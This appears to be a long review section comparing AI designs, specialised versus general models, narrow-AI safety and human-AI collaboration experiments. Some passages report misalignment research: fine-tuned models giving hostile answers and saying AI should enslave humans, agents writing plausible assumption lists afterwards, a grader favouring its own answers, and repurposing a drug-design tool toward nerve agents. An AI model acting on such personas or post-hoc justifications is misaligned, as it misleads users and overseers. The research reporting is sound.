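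How readable a model's reasoning is depends on training as well as architecture. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, trained one of OpenAI's open models to reason more briefly, which saves money. Another model rated how complete and understandable the reasoning was, on a scale from 0 to 4. On a set of hard science questions, the score fell from 3.79 to 3.48, with no change in architecture. The researchers then rewarded the model for reasoning that carried more information about its answer, which recovered 56 per cent of the loss and kept 80 per cent of the savings. A developer who chooses a readable architecture can therefore lose some of the benefit through training, but can also recover much of that loss through further training.

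### A planner with built-in objectives

Yann LeCun, a computer scientist at New York University, wants to replace the language model at the centre of AI. In 2022 he proposed a machine built around a world model, which predicts how a situation will change if the machine takes a given action. According to *GURU* (2026), his version predicts a compact numerical summary of the future and ignores details like the movement of every leaf, which he argues don't matter for planning.

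A small system in *The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (2026) shows how the planning works. The task is to move between two rooms, and the user supplies a picture of the goal:

1. The planner proposes 300 sequences of actions.
2. The world model predicts where each would lead.
3. A formula scores each result by its distance from the summary of the goal picture.
4. The planner keeps the best 30, proposes variations on them, and repeats the process for 30 rounds.

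LeCun argues that this design is more controllable than a language model because the machine can act only by finding a plan that scores well on objectives its designers wrote. Suppose a household robot scores each plan by the seconds it takes, plus 1,000 if it would hit someone, and picks the plan with the lowest score. A 10-second route through a child scores 1,010 and a 15-second route around the child scores 15, so the robot goes around even if training hasn't taught it to be careful.

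However, the penalty applies only to collisions the robot predicts. If its world model wrongly predicts that the child will step aside, the robot adds no penalty to the direct route's score of 10 and chooses that route. *A Control Theory of Predictability in Latent World Models* (2026) explains that such errors are likely because a planner considers actions that lead to situations unlike those the model was trained on, where the model has to extrapolate.

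The numerical summaries can also obscure whether an outcome is reversible. A cup that slides and a cup that tips over look similar, but only the slide is reversible. *The Sense Paradigm for World Models* (2026) reports that existing training methods give the two outcomes similar summaries, so the planner can't avoid the irreversible one. The paper proposes a different training objective as a remedy. Until such a remedy works broadly, a rule against irreversible actions, one of the most useful limits to put on an agent, would be hard to enforce in this architecture.

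LeCun's machine would have readable objectives, but its plans would consist of hidden numbers, which is in tension with the case for reasoning in words. Russell would object to giving a machine fixed objectives at all. Scientist AI would keep the prediction and leave out the goals.

Researchers have built only modest systems so far. *Value-guided action planning with JEPA world models* (Destrade, Bounou and colleagues, 2026), which LeCun co-wrote, says these models' ability to support planning "remains limited" and reports improvements on simple control tasks. The tests in *LePlanner* (2026) include going through a doorway, pushing an object and moving a jointed arm. *Planning as Likelihood Evaluation* (2026) adds that the search can take minutes per decision, and that in every such model so far people wrote the scoring formula by hand after training. These experiments measure whether a planner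 reaches its goal, not whether people can control it better than they can control a language model, so LeCun's claim still rests on reasoning about the design.

### Agents that show their work

Unger and Narayanan would keep today's models but change what the models give users. Developers usually judge an agent by its final output, and users may see little of how it got there. Their "white-box agent" would show its sources, assumptions, methods, uncertainties and intermediate work, so that a person could step in partway. An agent estimating the cost of a new bus route might produce a spreadsheet with its assumed passenger numbers in one column. A planner who knew that a school was about to close could change those numbers and keep the rest.

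This avoids part of the problem with chains of thought. If the total comes from the spreadsheet, the planner can check it without knowing what went on inside the model. The list of assumptions is less reliable, because an agent could write a plausible list afterwards.

The main obstacle Unger and Narayanan identify is a lack of training data on how work gets made. A model trained on a thousand Renaissance paintings, without the sketches or abandoned versions, may learn to produce a similar picture but not to take someone through the steps. Programming is the main exception, because public code repositories record how software changed at each stage. Law, medicine and many sciences have no comparable records.

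Unger and Narayanan imagine a world without open-source software to show what the repositories made possible. In that world, coding agents learned to produce finished programs that only a computer can read. Programmers could use such a program or reject it, but could not easily work on it with the agent. Unger and Narayanan think such agents would replace programmers instead of amplifying their abilities. This is plausible, though agents that write readable code can replace programmers too.

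Companies already collect records of how people work. Mercor specialises in this, and Meta has planned to record its employees' keystrokes. Unger and Narayanan note the paradox that firms mostly want these records for automation, although the same data could train white-box agents. Their proposal is a research agenda, which they call tentative, and includes no test of whether people work better with such an agent.

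## Specialised and general models compared, 2020 to 2026

Unlike white-box agents, narrow systems have a long record, and researchers have compared them with general models in many fields. These comparisons test whether narrow systems could deliver most of the benefit of AI, a claim on which Drexler's services and Suleyman's domain-specific superintelligence both depend.

The results look contradictory, partly because people call three different things narrow.

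| What people call narrow | Example | What it can do outside its field |
|---|---|---|
| A model that learned from one kind of data | AlphaFold | Nothing |
| A general model with further training for one field | A chatbot that a publisher has trained on case law | Most of what it could do before |
| A general model behind a restrictive scaffold | A hospital chatbot with instructions to discuss only medicine | Everything, once somebody removes the scaffold |

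AlphaFold would stay narrow even if it were stolen, because a thief could use it only to predict the shapes of proteins. The model behind the hospital chatbot may seem equally narrow to the chatbot's users, but a thief could also use it to write software or plan a fraud.

### How broad training produced skills that transfer

Before 2020, developers usually adjusted a separate model for each task, such as translating or sorting reviews, using examples of that task. Many people expected progress to continue task by task because it had done so for decades. A program that played chess well, for example, could not play draughts.

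In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), Brown and colleagues at OpenAI reported that GPT-3 could translate a sentence or add two-digit numbers when given a few examples in its prompt. They had trained it only to predict text, but text contains nearly every kind of intellectual work, and doing the work is often the best way to predict what comes next. A model that can add will better predict the last line of a sum, and one that can translate into French will better predict the French printed below an English sentence.

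The same internal parts of a model can also be useful for many tasks. In *RumiFold*, Lu, Bau and Jin (2026) trained a language model with 8 billion parameters to predict the shapes of proteins, leaving its original weights unchanged and training a smaller set of added weights. It learned this better than a model that started with shuffled or random weights, so its earlier training on text helped. The parts that came to track which bits of a protein touch each other overlapped with parts that had matched repeated words in text. The advantage from training on text might disappear if developers retrained the whole model.

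By 2023, general training transferred well enough for a general model to beat specialised models on tests in their own field. *From Medprompt to o1* (2024) reports that GPT-4, with careful prompting but no special medical training, scored 90.2 per cent on a set of medical licensing questions.

### A finance model and a programming contestant

Bloomberg, the financial data company, introduced a specialised model called BloombergGPT in 2023. It had 50 billion parameters, and Bloomberg trained it on 363 billion tokens of financial text and 345 billion tokens of general text. *BloombergGPT* (2023) compares it on financial and general tasks with other models, including GPT-NeoX, which took only a third as much computing to train. *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?* (2023) notes that BloombergGPT did significantly better than existing models on financial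 tasks.

BloombergGPT's lead did not extend to GPT-4, which came out the same month. On questions that require calculations from company reports, BloombergGPT got 43 per cent exactly right. GPT-4 got 69 to 76 per cent without seeing any examples, and ordinary people got 47 per cent, according to *A Comprehensive Survey on Integrating Large Language Models with Knowledge-Based Methods* (2025). OpenAI almost certainly used far more computing power to train GPT-4, so this doesn't show that financial data were useless. But OpenAI could spread the cost of that computing over customers in every field, which Bloomberg could not do.

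OpenAI later ran a closer comparison on its own models, reported in *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025). It started with o1, a general model rated 1,673 on the contest site CodeForces. More training on programming raised the rating to 1,807. Engineers then built a procedure around the model for the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a contest for school students. The resulting system, o1-ioi, wrote 10,000 programs for each part of a problem, grouped those that gave the same outputs, ranked the groups and submitted up to 50 programs per problem. With the full procedure, it was rated 2,214 on CodeForces.

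At the olympiad, o1-ioi scored 213 points, in the middle of the field. Picking 50 programs at random would have scored 156, so the engineering added 57 points. OpenAI then gave the same problems to o3, a later general model with no procedure designed for the contest. It scored 396, above the gold-medal threshold of about 360, and had a CodeForces rating of 2,724. It had also learned one of the engineers' techniques without instruction. When a fast program might be wrong, it wrote a slow, simple one and checked that their answers matched.

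Specialisation gave o1-ioi a lead over the general model it came from, but the next general model, o3, erased that lead. OpenAI had trained o3 with much more computing, so the comparison is between two generations of model rather than two models trained with equal amounts of computing. Developers can also specialise the newer model. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (2026) describes a new round of specialised training, which its developers tested on the 2025 and 2026 olympiads.

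### Two opposite results in medicine

OpenEvidence is a chatbot for doctors, trained on medical literature. Two studies from June 2026 compared it with leading general models and reached opposite conclusions.

*Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026) used 620 questions that doctors had put to OpenEvidence. Another 149 doctors compared pairs of answers without knowing which system wrote each answer. A system's score is the percentage of comparisons it won minus the percentage it lost. For accuracy, OpenEvidence scored 24.7, Claude Opus 4.8 −1.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro −2.1 and GPT-5.5 −21.1. OpenEvidence also led on usefulness, completeness and the quality of its sources.

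The other study, by Eric Oermann and colleagues at NYU Langone, a New York hospital system, found that general models did better than OpenEvidence and a rival specialised tool. According to Spichak's *Generalist Versus Specialist* (2026), AI models graded the answers to 500 questions from standard benchmarks, and then 12 doctors graded the answers to 100 real questions. Feng and colleagues point out that the real questions came from a version of ChatGPT for organisations. So on real questions, each kind of tool did better when the questions came from its own users.

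Both studies have other weaknesses. OpenEvidence ran the survey for Feng's team and paid the doctors, and only about one in 80 of the doctors it contacted completed it. Feng and colleagues analysed the data independently and published it. OpenEvidence accuses Oermann's team of hiding a conflict of interest, while Oermann says his team disclosed what the rules required. The benchmark part of Oermann's study is the least convincing, because AI graders can be biased. In Feng's study, GPT-5.5 clearly favoured its own answers.

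On questions from HealthBench, a benchmark that both studies used, the doctors in Feng's study still preferred OpenEvidence for accuracy, but by 14 points. OpenEvidence probably has an advantage for the quick questions it was designed for. Adam Rodman, a doctor who directs AI programmes at a research centre, told Spichak that he uses OpenEvidence to look up a drug dose and a general model for a second opinion on a tricky case. Neither study measured whether patients did better.

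Extra medical training does not reliably help. *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026) reports that Google's medically trained MedGemma models were about as accurate as its ordinary models of the same size. *EHR-R1* (2025) does report a large gain from training on health records. Its model scored 0.67 out of 1 on clinical decisions, compared with 0.32 for GPT-4o, though GPT-4o was more than a year old by then.

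### Legal research

The label "specialised" is a poor guide to quality in law. *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) tested AI tools on 1,647 yes-or-no questions about unemployment insurance in the American states. Two expensive professional products, Westlaw AI and Lexis+ AI, got only 58 and 64 per cent right. A general language model with a standard search tool got 66 or 70 per cent (the paper gives both figures), and STARA, a research tool for statutes, got 83 per cent.

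STARA also uses a language model, but its advantage comes from preparing the law before the model reads it. The software records which section each clause belongs to and attaches the definitions and cross-references the clause depends on. Some of the researchers had helped to build STARA, which is a reason for caution. But they found that many of its apparent errors were laws that government lawyers had missed, and correcting for these raised its accuracy to 92 per cent. They did not make the same correction for the commercial products.

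Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, has since trained a Chinese general model, Qwen3.5, further on professional work (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026, *Thomson*). In the company's own tests, the model's average score on legal tasks rose from 73.3 to 78.4, level with Claude Opus 4.8 at 78.3. These tests also showed improvement on some tasks that the training had not targeted, but the model's coding score fell from 43.9 to 39.9. The final training run cost less than $450,000, and the whole project cost about $40 million.

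This helps firms that want control of their own AI, but the result is still a general model, with more legal knowledge. *LexRubric* (2026), a test of Chinese legal work, found that leading general models beat most legal ones. One small legal model, LegalOne-8B, beat several general models, so specialisation can still be worthwhile for a firm that wants a model that is cheap to run.

General models also improve quickly. On a benchmark from the legal AI company Harvey, the share of tasks on which the best system met every requirement rose from about 7 per cent in May 2026 to 25 per cent in October, according to *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (2026). A firm that spends a year building a specialised model therefore has to beat the general models available when it finishes.

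### Weather and proteins

Weather forecasting is the clearest success for narrow AI. In February 2025, the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) began using an AI model daily alongside its physics-based one. ECMWF (2025) reported that the AI model was up to 20 per cent better on many measures, including tropical cyclone tracks, and used about 1,000 times less energy per forecast. In July, the centre added an AI version that produces 51 slightly different forecasts to show the range of possible weather. According to ECMWF, this version ran at a lower resolution than the physics-based system at launch.

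Forecasters worried that AI models would predict extreme weather poorly. As *Beyond the record* (2026) explains, these models learn from only a few decades of past weather, whereas the equations of physics apply to a record heatwave as they do to an ordinary day. One study found AI models worse than physics-based models on record-breaking events, but *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (2026) attributes much of that result to the design of the comparison. It finds that AI models forecast even record heat better when both kinds of model give probabilities.

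These tests compare narrow AI with a physics simulation, not a chatbot, so they show that narrow AI can be extremely useful, but not that it beats general AI. Protein structure allows a direct comparison. Liu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Calpha*, asked four leading chat models to write out the positions of a protein's atoms without using tools. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the models averaged between 0.15 and 0.22, while a random chain scores about 0.14. On one full set of 334 proteins, the specialised model ESMFold averaged 0.87, and another specialised model that also uses information about related proteins averaged 0.94.

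Liu and colleagues then tried to give a chat model this skill. Their system passes information from a specialised protein model through the chat model to another specialised model, which produces the structure. It averaged 0.808 on the 334 proteins. A similar system without the chat model averaged 0.822, so including the chat model required more computing without improving accuracy. The protein training also made the chat model worse at other tasks, and its score on a set of general knowledge questions fell from 77.4 to 70.3 per cent.

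RumiFold did better, scoring 0.840 against 0.832 for a small specialised model, though it too relies on a protein model to read the sequence. Its main attraction is that it can then discuss the protein. It also predicted proteins' functions slightly better than a leading specialised model. For folding alone, a general agent would do better to call AlphaFold, as existing agents can.

Specialised models thus have their clearest lead where the data are measurements and the output has a fixed form, and they can be both more accurate and much cheaper there. In law, medicine and programming, where a request can involve almost anything, the competitive specialised systems tend to be built on general models. The claim that narrow systems could deliver most of the benefit is plausible for forecasting and parts of biology, but it holds for office work only if "narrow" includes general models with extra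 training or a scaffold.

### What MAI-DxO tested

Suleyman's own example of domain-specific superintelligence is MAI-DxO, a diagnostic system from Microsoft. He wrote that it got 85 per cent of a medical journal's case challenges right, while human doctors "max out at about 20%". Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025), in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, describe the test. They took 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and made each into a game:

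1. The doctor or AI reads two or three sentences about a patient.
2. They ask questions or order tests. A language model with the full case file answers, and invents plausible results for tests that the file doesn't mention.
3. They commit to a diagnosis. Another language model grades it from 1 to 5, and a 4 or 5 counts as correct.

| | Correct diagnoses | Average cost per patient |
|---|---|---|
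| 21 doctors | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| GPT-4o alone | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, on a budget | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, several runs combined | 85.5% | $7,184 |

The doctors were severely handicapped because they were all generalists, who would normally send such patients to a specialist, and the rules barred them from using search engines, medical websites or AI. They attempted only the 56 newest cases. Their average score was 20 per cent, and the best of them scored 41 per cent.

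None of the 304 patients was healthy or had a trivial condition, so the test could not measure how often MAI-DxO would diagnose a disease in someone who had none. Nori and colleagues acknowledge this and do not claim that the system is ready for clinics.

The table also shows that most of the ability comes from the general model. OpenAI's o3, a general model that also won a notional gold medal for programming, got 78.6 per cent with a few lines of instructions. That closes about nine-tenths of the gap between the doctors and Microsoft's best result. MAI-DxO is a scaffold that has one general model play five doctors. One keeps a list of likely diseases, another chooses tests, another argues against the leading diagnosis, another objects to expensive tests, and the last checks the others' work.

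The scaffold helped most by reducing costs. In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. Used alone, o3 treated an antibiotic as the likely cause, ordered a brain scan and reached the wrong diagnosis at a cost of $3,431. MAI-DxO included a question about whether the patient had swallowed any sanitiser and reached the right diagnosis for $795. However, *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026) cites an evaluation in which other medical scaffolds improved accuracy modestly but used more than ten times as many tokens.

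Suleyman argued that domain-specific systems pose less severe problems of alignment and containment. MAI-DxO can only ask questions, order tests and give a diagnosis, so it is easier to supervise in use than an agent with a browser. But it relies on o3, a general model that someone had to build first and that whoever has it must still keep secure. MAI-DxO is therefore not evidence that medical superintelligence is possible without general AI.

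### Narrow training with broad effects

Further training on one task can make a model behave harmfully on unrelated ones. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw and didn't mention it. On a selected set of questions unrelated to programming, the model then gave harmful or hostile answers about 20 per cent of the time, and sometimes said that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave no such answers to the same questions.

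In a control experiment, the flawed code stayed the same, but the user asked for it in order to teach a class about security. The resulting model gave hardly any hostile answers, so the code itself did not cause the damage. Training probably made the original model behave like a malicious character in general because that was the easiest way to get it to write secretly harmful code.

In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Turner, Soligo and colleagues produced the same effect by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous sports tips. Some of their models gave misaligned answers up to 40 per cent of the time, and the effect appeared even in a model with half a billion parameters. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang and colleagues at OpenAI traced much of the effect to a pattern of activity inside the model that they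 associated with toxic characters. Training on a few hundred examples of good behaviour reversed the misalignment.

These experiments used deliberately bad data, so they do not show that training a model on sound legal advice will make it malicious. But a clinic's records or a firm's old code may contain bad work that nobody has noticed. Someone who tests the resulting model only on medicine or code could miss a change in its behaviour on other subjects.

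### Leaving one subject out

One alternative to a specialised model is a general model that lacks knowledge of a particular subject. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues filtered out training text that could help someone make a biological weapon, then trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. The models did poorly on questions about that subject but matched unfiltered models on unrelated subjects.

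The ignorance was also hard to undo. It lasted through up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of the missing material, far more than the best methods of removing knowledge after training can withstand. This matters most for models that anyone can download, because their developers can't supervise how people use them.

The filtered models could still use dangerous information if someone put it in the prompt, so one with a search tool could look up what it had never learned. Filtering is harder to apply to subjects that overlap with useful work, because a model that knew nothing about breaking into computers would be poor at helping to defend them. A very capable model might also work out some of what the filter removed.

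### When the specialist is dangerous

The safety case for narrow AI is strong when a model is trained on only one kind of data. A weather model has no information about people, passwords or its own off switch, so it cannot deceive or resist its operators. Training it to forecast better would not give it these abilities. Loss of human control is therefore much less of a concern with a thousand such models than with one general agent.

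The main objection is that people can misuse a model that is perfectly under control. *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (2022) describes a test of a very narrow program that designs medicines and normally penalises toxicity. Urbina and colleagues changed its scoring to reward toxicity, and within six hours it had proposed 40,000 molecules, including the nerve agent VX. They made none of the molecules, and making such a substance is a difficult further step.

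General models can at least refuse a task, whereas specialised programs for designing proteins take a structure or a sequence as input and cannot check what it is for. In *Agentic BAIM-LLM Evaluation (ABLE)*, Cai, Jeyapragasan and colleagues (2026) tested whether 15 leading language models could operate such programs, in work that could serve good or bad purposes. Seven refused every task. The best of the others did well enough for the researchers to conclude that language models can substantially lower the barriers to protein design.

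Those tests also suggest that a narrow system may not stay narrow in use. A protein-design program that once required an expert becomes available to anyone whose general agent can run it. A narrow program that finds software flaws can also be used broadly, because its owner can use it to repair systems or to break into them.

Developers can filter the training data of specialised models too. The data for Evo 2, a model trained on DNA, excluded the genomes of viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants. But the model and many of these genomes are public, so a skilled user could try to train the model on them.

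## Whether people do better with AI assistance: experiments, 2021 to 2026

The comparisons of specialised and general models mostly tested machines on their own. Licklider's partnership, Shneiderman's high-control designs and the economists' pro-worker tools all keep a person involved in the work, and their advocates generally expect this to improve results. Researchers have tested that expectation in hundreds of experiments.

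"Better" can mean two things. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) uses "augmentation" to mean that the pair beats the person alone, and "synergy" to mean that the pair beats either the person or the machine alone. If a doctor gets 60 per cent of diagnoses right, a program gets 80 per cent, and the doctor using the program gets 70 per cent, that is augmentation without synergy, and patients would do better with the program alone. Augmentation is a reasonable standard where the law or safety requires a person anyway, but synergy is the relevant one for choosing between an assistant and a fully automatic system.

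### What 106 experiments found

Vaccaro and her colleagues combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Because the experiments measured different things, the researchers converted each result into an effect size, roughly the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation (how much individual scores typically vary). People working with AI scored 0.64 higher than people working alone, but 0.23 lower than whichever of the two, person or AI, did better alone. On a test with a standard deviation of 10 points, those differences would be 6.4 and 2.3 points.

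The average conceals large differences between kinds of experiment.

| Experiments | Pair compared with the better partner alone |
|---|---|
| All | −0.23 |
| Decision tasks | −0.27 |
| Creation tasks | +0.19 |
| Person stronger than machine | +0.46 |
| Machine stronger than person | −0.54 |

In a decision task, people choose from a fixed set of options, such as labelling a review real or fake. In a creation task, they produce something open-ended, like a text or an image. The gain on creation tasks is based on only 34 results and could be due to chance, although the difference between creation and decision tasks probably isn't. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work includes a lot of routine filling-in that a machine can do while the person supplies the idea. In most of the decision experiments, the person and the machine each made the whole decision, and the person then chose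 the final answer. Only three experiments assigned them separate parts of the task in advance.

In one of the experiments, people working with a program's help got the best results on a task that people did better than the program, but not on a task that the program did better. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55 per cent of the time, the program 73 per cent, and people who saw the program's answers 69 per cent. With photographs of birds, the program again scored 73 per cent, but people scored 81 per cent alone and 90 per cent with its help.

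If the person's mistakes were unrelated to the program's, at least one of them would be right on 88 per cent of the reviews (1 − 0.45 × 0.27) and 95 per cent of the birds (1 − 0.19 × 0.27). Both pairs could therefore have beaten the program. People judging birds achieved most of the possible improvement, while people judging reviews did worse than if they had copied every answer. Vaccaro and colleagues' explanation is that people who are good at a task also know when to overrule the machine. That seems likely, and it suggests that people may be poor supervisors of machines that are better than they are at a task.

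### Newer models and better arrangements

Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to search for, read and analyse experiments on generative AI. By October 2026 the agents had found 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. Human-AI pairs did better than people alone by 0.53, but worse than the better partner alone by 0.35.

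The second figure comes from only 54 experiments, because most researchers never tested the AI alone. The figure falls to 0.20 without the outliers. The team checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage, and peer-reviewed experiments lag behind the latest models. Still, the new analysis gives no sign that generative AI has fixed the problem.

In a trial published in 2024, 50 doctors each had an hour to work through up to six written cases. Those with a language model scored 76 per cent and those without it scored 74 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it, according to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*.

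Doctors gained much more in a later study, *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases*. After seeing suggestions from Claude Sonnet 4.5, 15 senior orthopaedic doctors raised their accuracy on 40 cases from 59 to 83 per cent, and 27 less senior ones raised theirs from 42 to 69 per cent. They diagnosed the same cases twice, so a second look may account for some of the gain.

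The best evidence for synergy comes from people talking with an AI. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026) analysed the answers of 667 people to multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. People alone got 55.5 per cent right, and GPT-4o alone got 71 per cent. People who could talk to GPT-4o did better than either. Even Llama-3.1-8B, a small model that got 39 per cent right, raised people's scores by about 16 percentage points. People also improved on questions that the AI could not solve alone, so they were not just copying its answers.

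Riedl and Weidmann then applied their method to a 2021 experiment in which 1,621 people received an AI's advice and an explanation but could not reply. On every question the AI got wrong, people with advice did worse than people without it. The tasks and models differed between the experiments, so they don't cleanly compare conversation with advice, but the result fits the idea that a person and an AI working together need some way to find their mistakes.

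Feedback may help too. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-examined the 74 papers behind the first meta-analysis and found that most gave people no chance to learn from their results. Explanations were associated with synergy when people also learned whether they had been right, and with losses when they did not. In the 2026 analysis, dividing the work between person and machine was associated with better results by both standards. These comparisons suggest designs to test but don't prove that the designs work, because the experiments also differed in other ways.

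### One model, two tutors

A school experiment in Turkey provides more direct evidence that design matters. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) tested two chatbots on nearly 1,000 high-school students in autumn 2023. In each 90-minute session, a teacher reviewed a mathematics topic, students practised, and then they took an exam without help. The researchers randomly assigned whole classes to practise with books and notes, with a plain chatbot, or with a tutor chatbot.

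Both chatbots ran on GPT-4. The tutor's instructions included the correct solution to each problem, common student mistakes, and a direction to give hints without revealing the answer. The table gives scores out of 100, using the average for the classes without AI and the estimated effect of each chatbot.

| Help during practice | Practice score | Later exam score |
|---|---|---|
| Books and notes | 28.4 | 32.1 |
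| Plain chatbot | 42.1 | 26.7 |
| Tutor | 64.5 | 31.7 |

The plain chatbot raised practice scores by 48 per cent but lowered exam scores by 17 per cent. The tutor raised practice scores by 127 per cent and left exam scores roughly unchanged. Both used the same model and classes were randomly assigned to them, so neither a more capable model nor keener students can explain the difference, and testing the model alone would not have revealed it.

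The tutor's instructions changed both its accuracy and how readily it gave answers. An earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, tries to separate the effects of these changes. Students most often asked the plain chatbot "What is the answer?", and its reply was correct only 51 per cent of the time. But its logical errors on a practice problem had no clear effect on how students did on the matching exam problem. The researchers concluded that the chatbot harmed students mainly because they relied on it instead of working through the problems.

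Students with the plain chatbot did not notice that they had learned less, and those with the tutor thought they had done better in the exam than they had. A company that relied on user satisfaction would therefore have little reason to replace the plain chatbot with the tutor.

The tutor avoided harm, but it did not teach students more than books did, and teachers had to write material for every problem. Later tutors have produced small gains. Hamsa Bastani discusses a follow-up in Knowledge at Wharton's *How personalized AI tutors can help students learn*. All the students had the same AI tutor, but an algorithm chose the order of problems for some of them. Those students scored 0.15 standard deviations higher on the exam, enough to move an average student from the 50th to about the 56th percentile. *One Click Away* reports a two-year trial of Khanmigo in 18 Tennessee middle schools. Khanmigo's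 developers had set it to coach students instead of giving answers, and it raised achievement by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year. Students used it alongside Khan Academy's ordinary exercises, which may account for part of the gain.

### Skills that people fail to learn, or lose

Professionals can miss out on learning in the same way. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), 52 software developers had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with a programming library they had not used before. Half of them, chosen at random, had an AI assistant that could write all the code. That half scored 17 per cent lower on a quiz taken afterwards without AI. They weren't significantly faster at the tasks on average either, partly because some of them spent so long writing questions to the assistant.

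Quiz scores seemed to depend on how the developers used the assistant. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the developers into six patterns of use. Average scores ranged from 65 to 86 per cent in the three patterns where people kept thinking, for instance by asking for explanations or only about concepts, and from 24 to 39 per cent in the other three. Each pattern covers only a handful of people. They also chose how to use the assistant, so better programmers may simply have asked better questions.

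The effect also appears outside programming. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, 2026) reports randomised trials with 1,222 people on tasks that included mathematical reasoning and reading comprehension. People given AI did better while they had it, but once it was removed, they did worse and were more likely to give up than people who had never had it.

The developers' quiz, taken without AI, covered reading code and finding bugs. These skills matter even if AI will always be available, because people need them to check what an AI has written. People tolerate losing some skills, as Guest conceded about long division, but someone who never learns these can't supervise an AI's coding, even if that is their job.

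Bainbridge warned about experts losing skills they already had, and the evidence on that is mixed. The best-known study comes from Poland, where four clinics introduced AI that points out possible growths during a colonoscopy. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on doctors' reasoning, 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4 per cent of 795 examinations in the three months before the change. In the three months after, the rate fell to 22.4 per cent in the 648 examinations they did without AI. The researchers suspect that constant exposure to such tools makes doctors "less motivated, less focused", Scientific American reported. But the study did not assign patients at random, so differences in the patients or the season might explain some of the drop.

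A Norwegian trial looked for the same effect and did not find it. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after they used AI. They counted the examinations in which a doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
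|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. Once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, neither group did significantly better or worse after using AI than before. But the trial had too few doctors to rule out a moderate loss of skill. For the experienced group, the margin of error includes a fall from 28.3 to about 23 per cent, nearly as large as the fall in Poland. Experienced doctors may lose some skill from using AI, but neither study is strong enough to establish whether they do.

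### What workers say they want

Some advocates of human-centred AI would keep people in the work because the people want to be there. Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025), in *Future of Work with AI Agents*, measured this with what they call the Human Agency Scale:

- H1: the AI does the task entirely on its own.
- H2: it needs minimal human input.
- H3: person and AI are equal partners and outperform either alone.
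- H4: the AI needs human input to succeed.
- H5: the AI cannot function without continuous human involvement.

Between January and May 2025, researchers surveyed 1,500 American workers in 104 occupations. The workers first talked about their jobs in a short recorded interview, then rated tasks they did themselves, 844 in all. A panel of 52 AI specialists rated what was technically feasible.

On 46.1 per cent of the tasks, workers' average answer favoured having AI do the whole task, and their most common reason was to free up time for more valuable work. In art, design and media, the figure was only 17.1 per cent. H3 was the most common choice in 47 of the 104 occupations, and editors were the only group that mostly chose H5. On 47.5 per cent of tasks, workers wanted more human involvement than the specialists thought necessary.

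The popularity of "equal partnership" in the survey is not direct evidence that people want it. The survey asked "how much collaboration between you and the AI system would be needed" to do the task effectively, and presented H3, the "equal partnership" level, as moderate collaboration. The option also didn't mention the pair outperforming either partner alone, which the average experiment has not found.

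Shao and colleagues acknowledge that workers may not know what AI can do, and that some may hide their views out of concern for their jobs. The survey also leaves out tasks that don't exist yet. People can be wrong about how a tool affects them, as the Turkish students were, and patients or customers might answer differently from the people who serve them. The survey is still good evidence against treating all work alike, since the same person may want to hand over one task and keep another.

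### Beyond the length of an experiment

Most of these experiments lasted between an hour and a few months, too short to show whether a developer who learned less during the experiment catches up by the following year, or whether people get better at working with AI after long practice. According to *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), experiments can measure learning only on a small scale, while AI companies' records cover use on a very large scale but don't include whether anyone learned anything.

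*When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) covers a longer period, following 10,419 competitive programmers from 2018 to 2025. They practised on a website that enforced no limit on AI, and some went on to contests that ban AI and supervise entrants in person. The results are consistent with those contests admitting people who had used AI to support their practice and excluding people who had used it to avoid practising. The programmers chose how to practise, so the study can't isolate the effect of AI. It does suggest that unaided tests will remain useful, since two people can hand in the same AI-assisted work and have very different skills.

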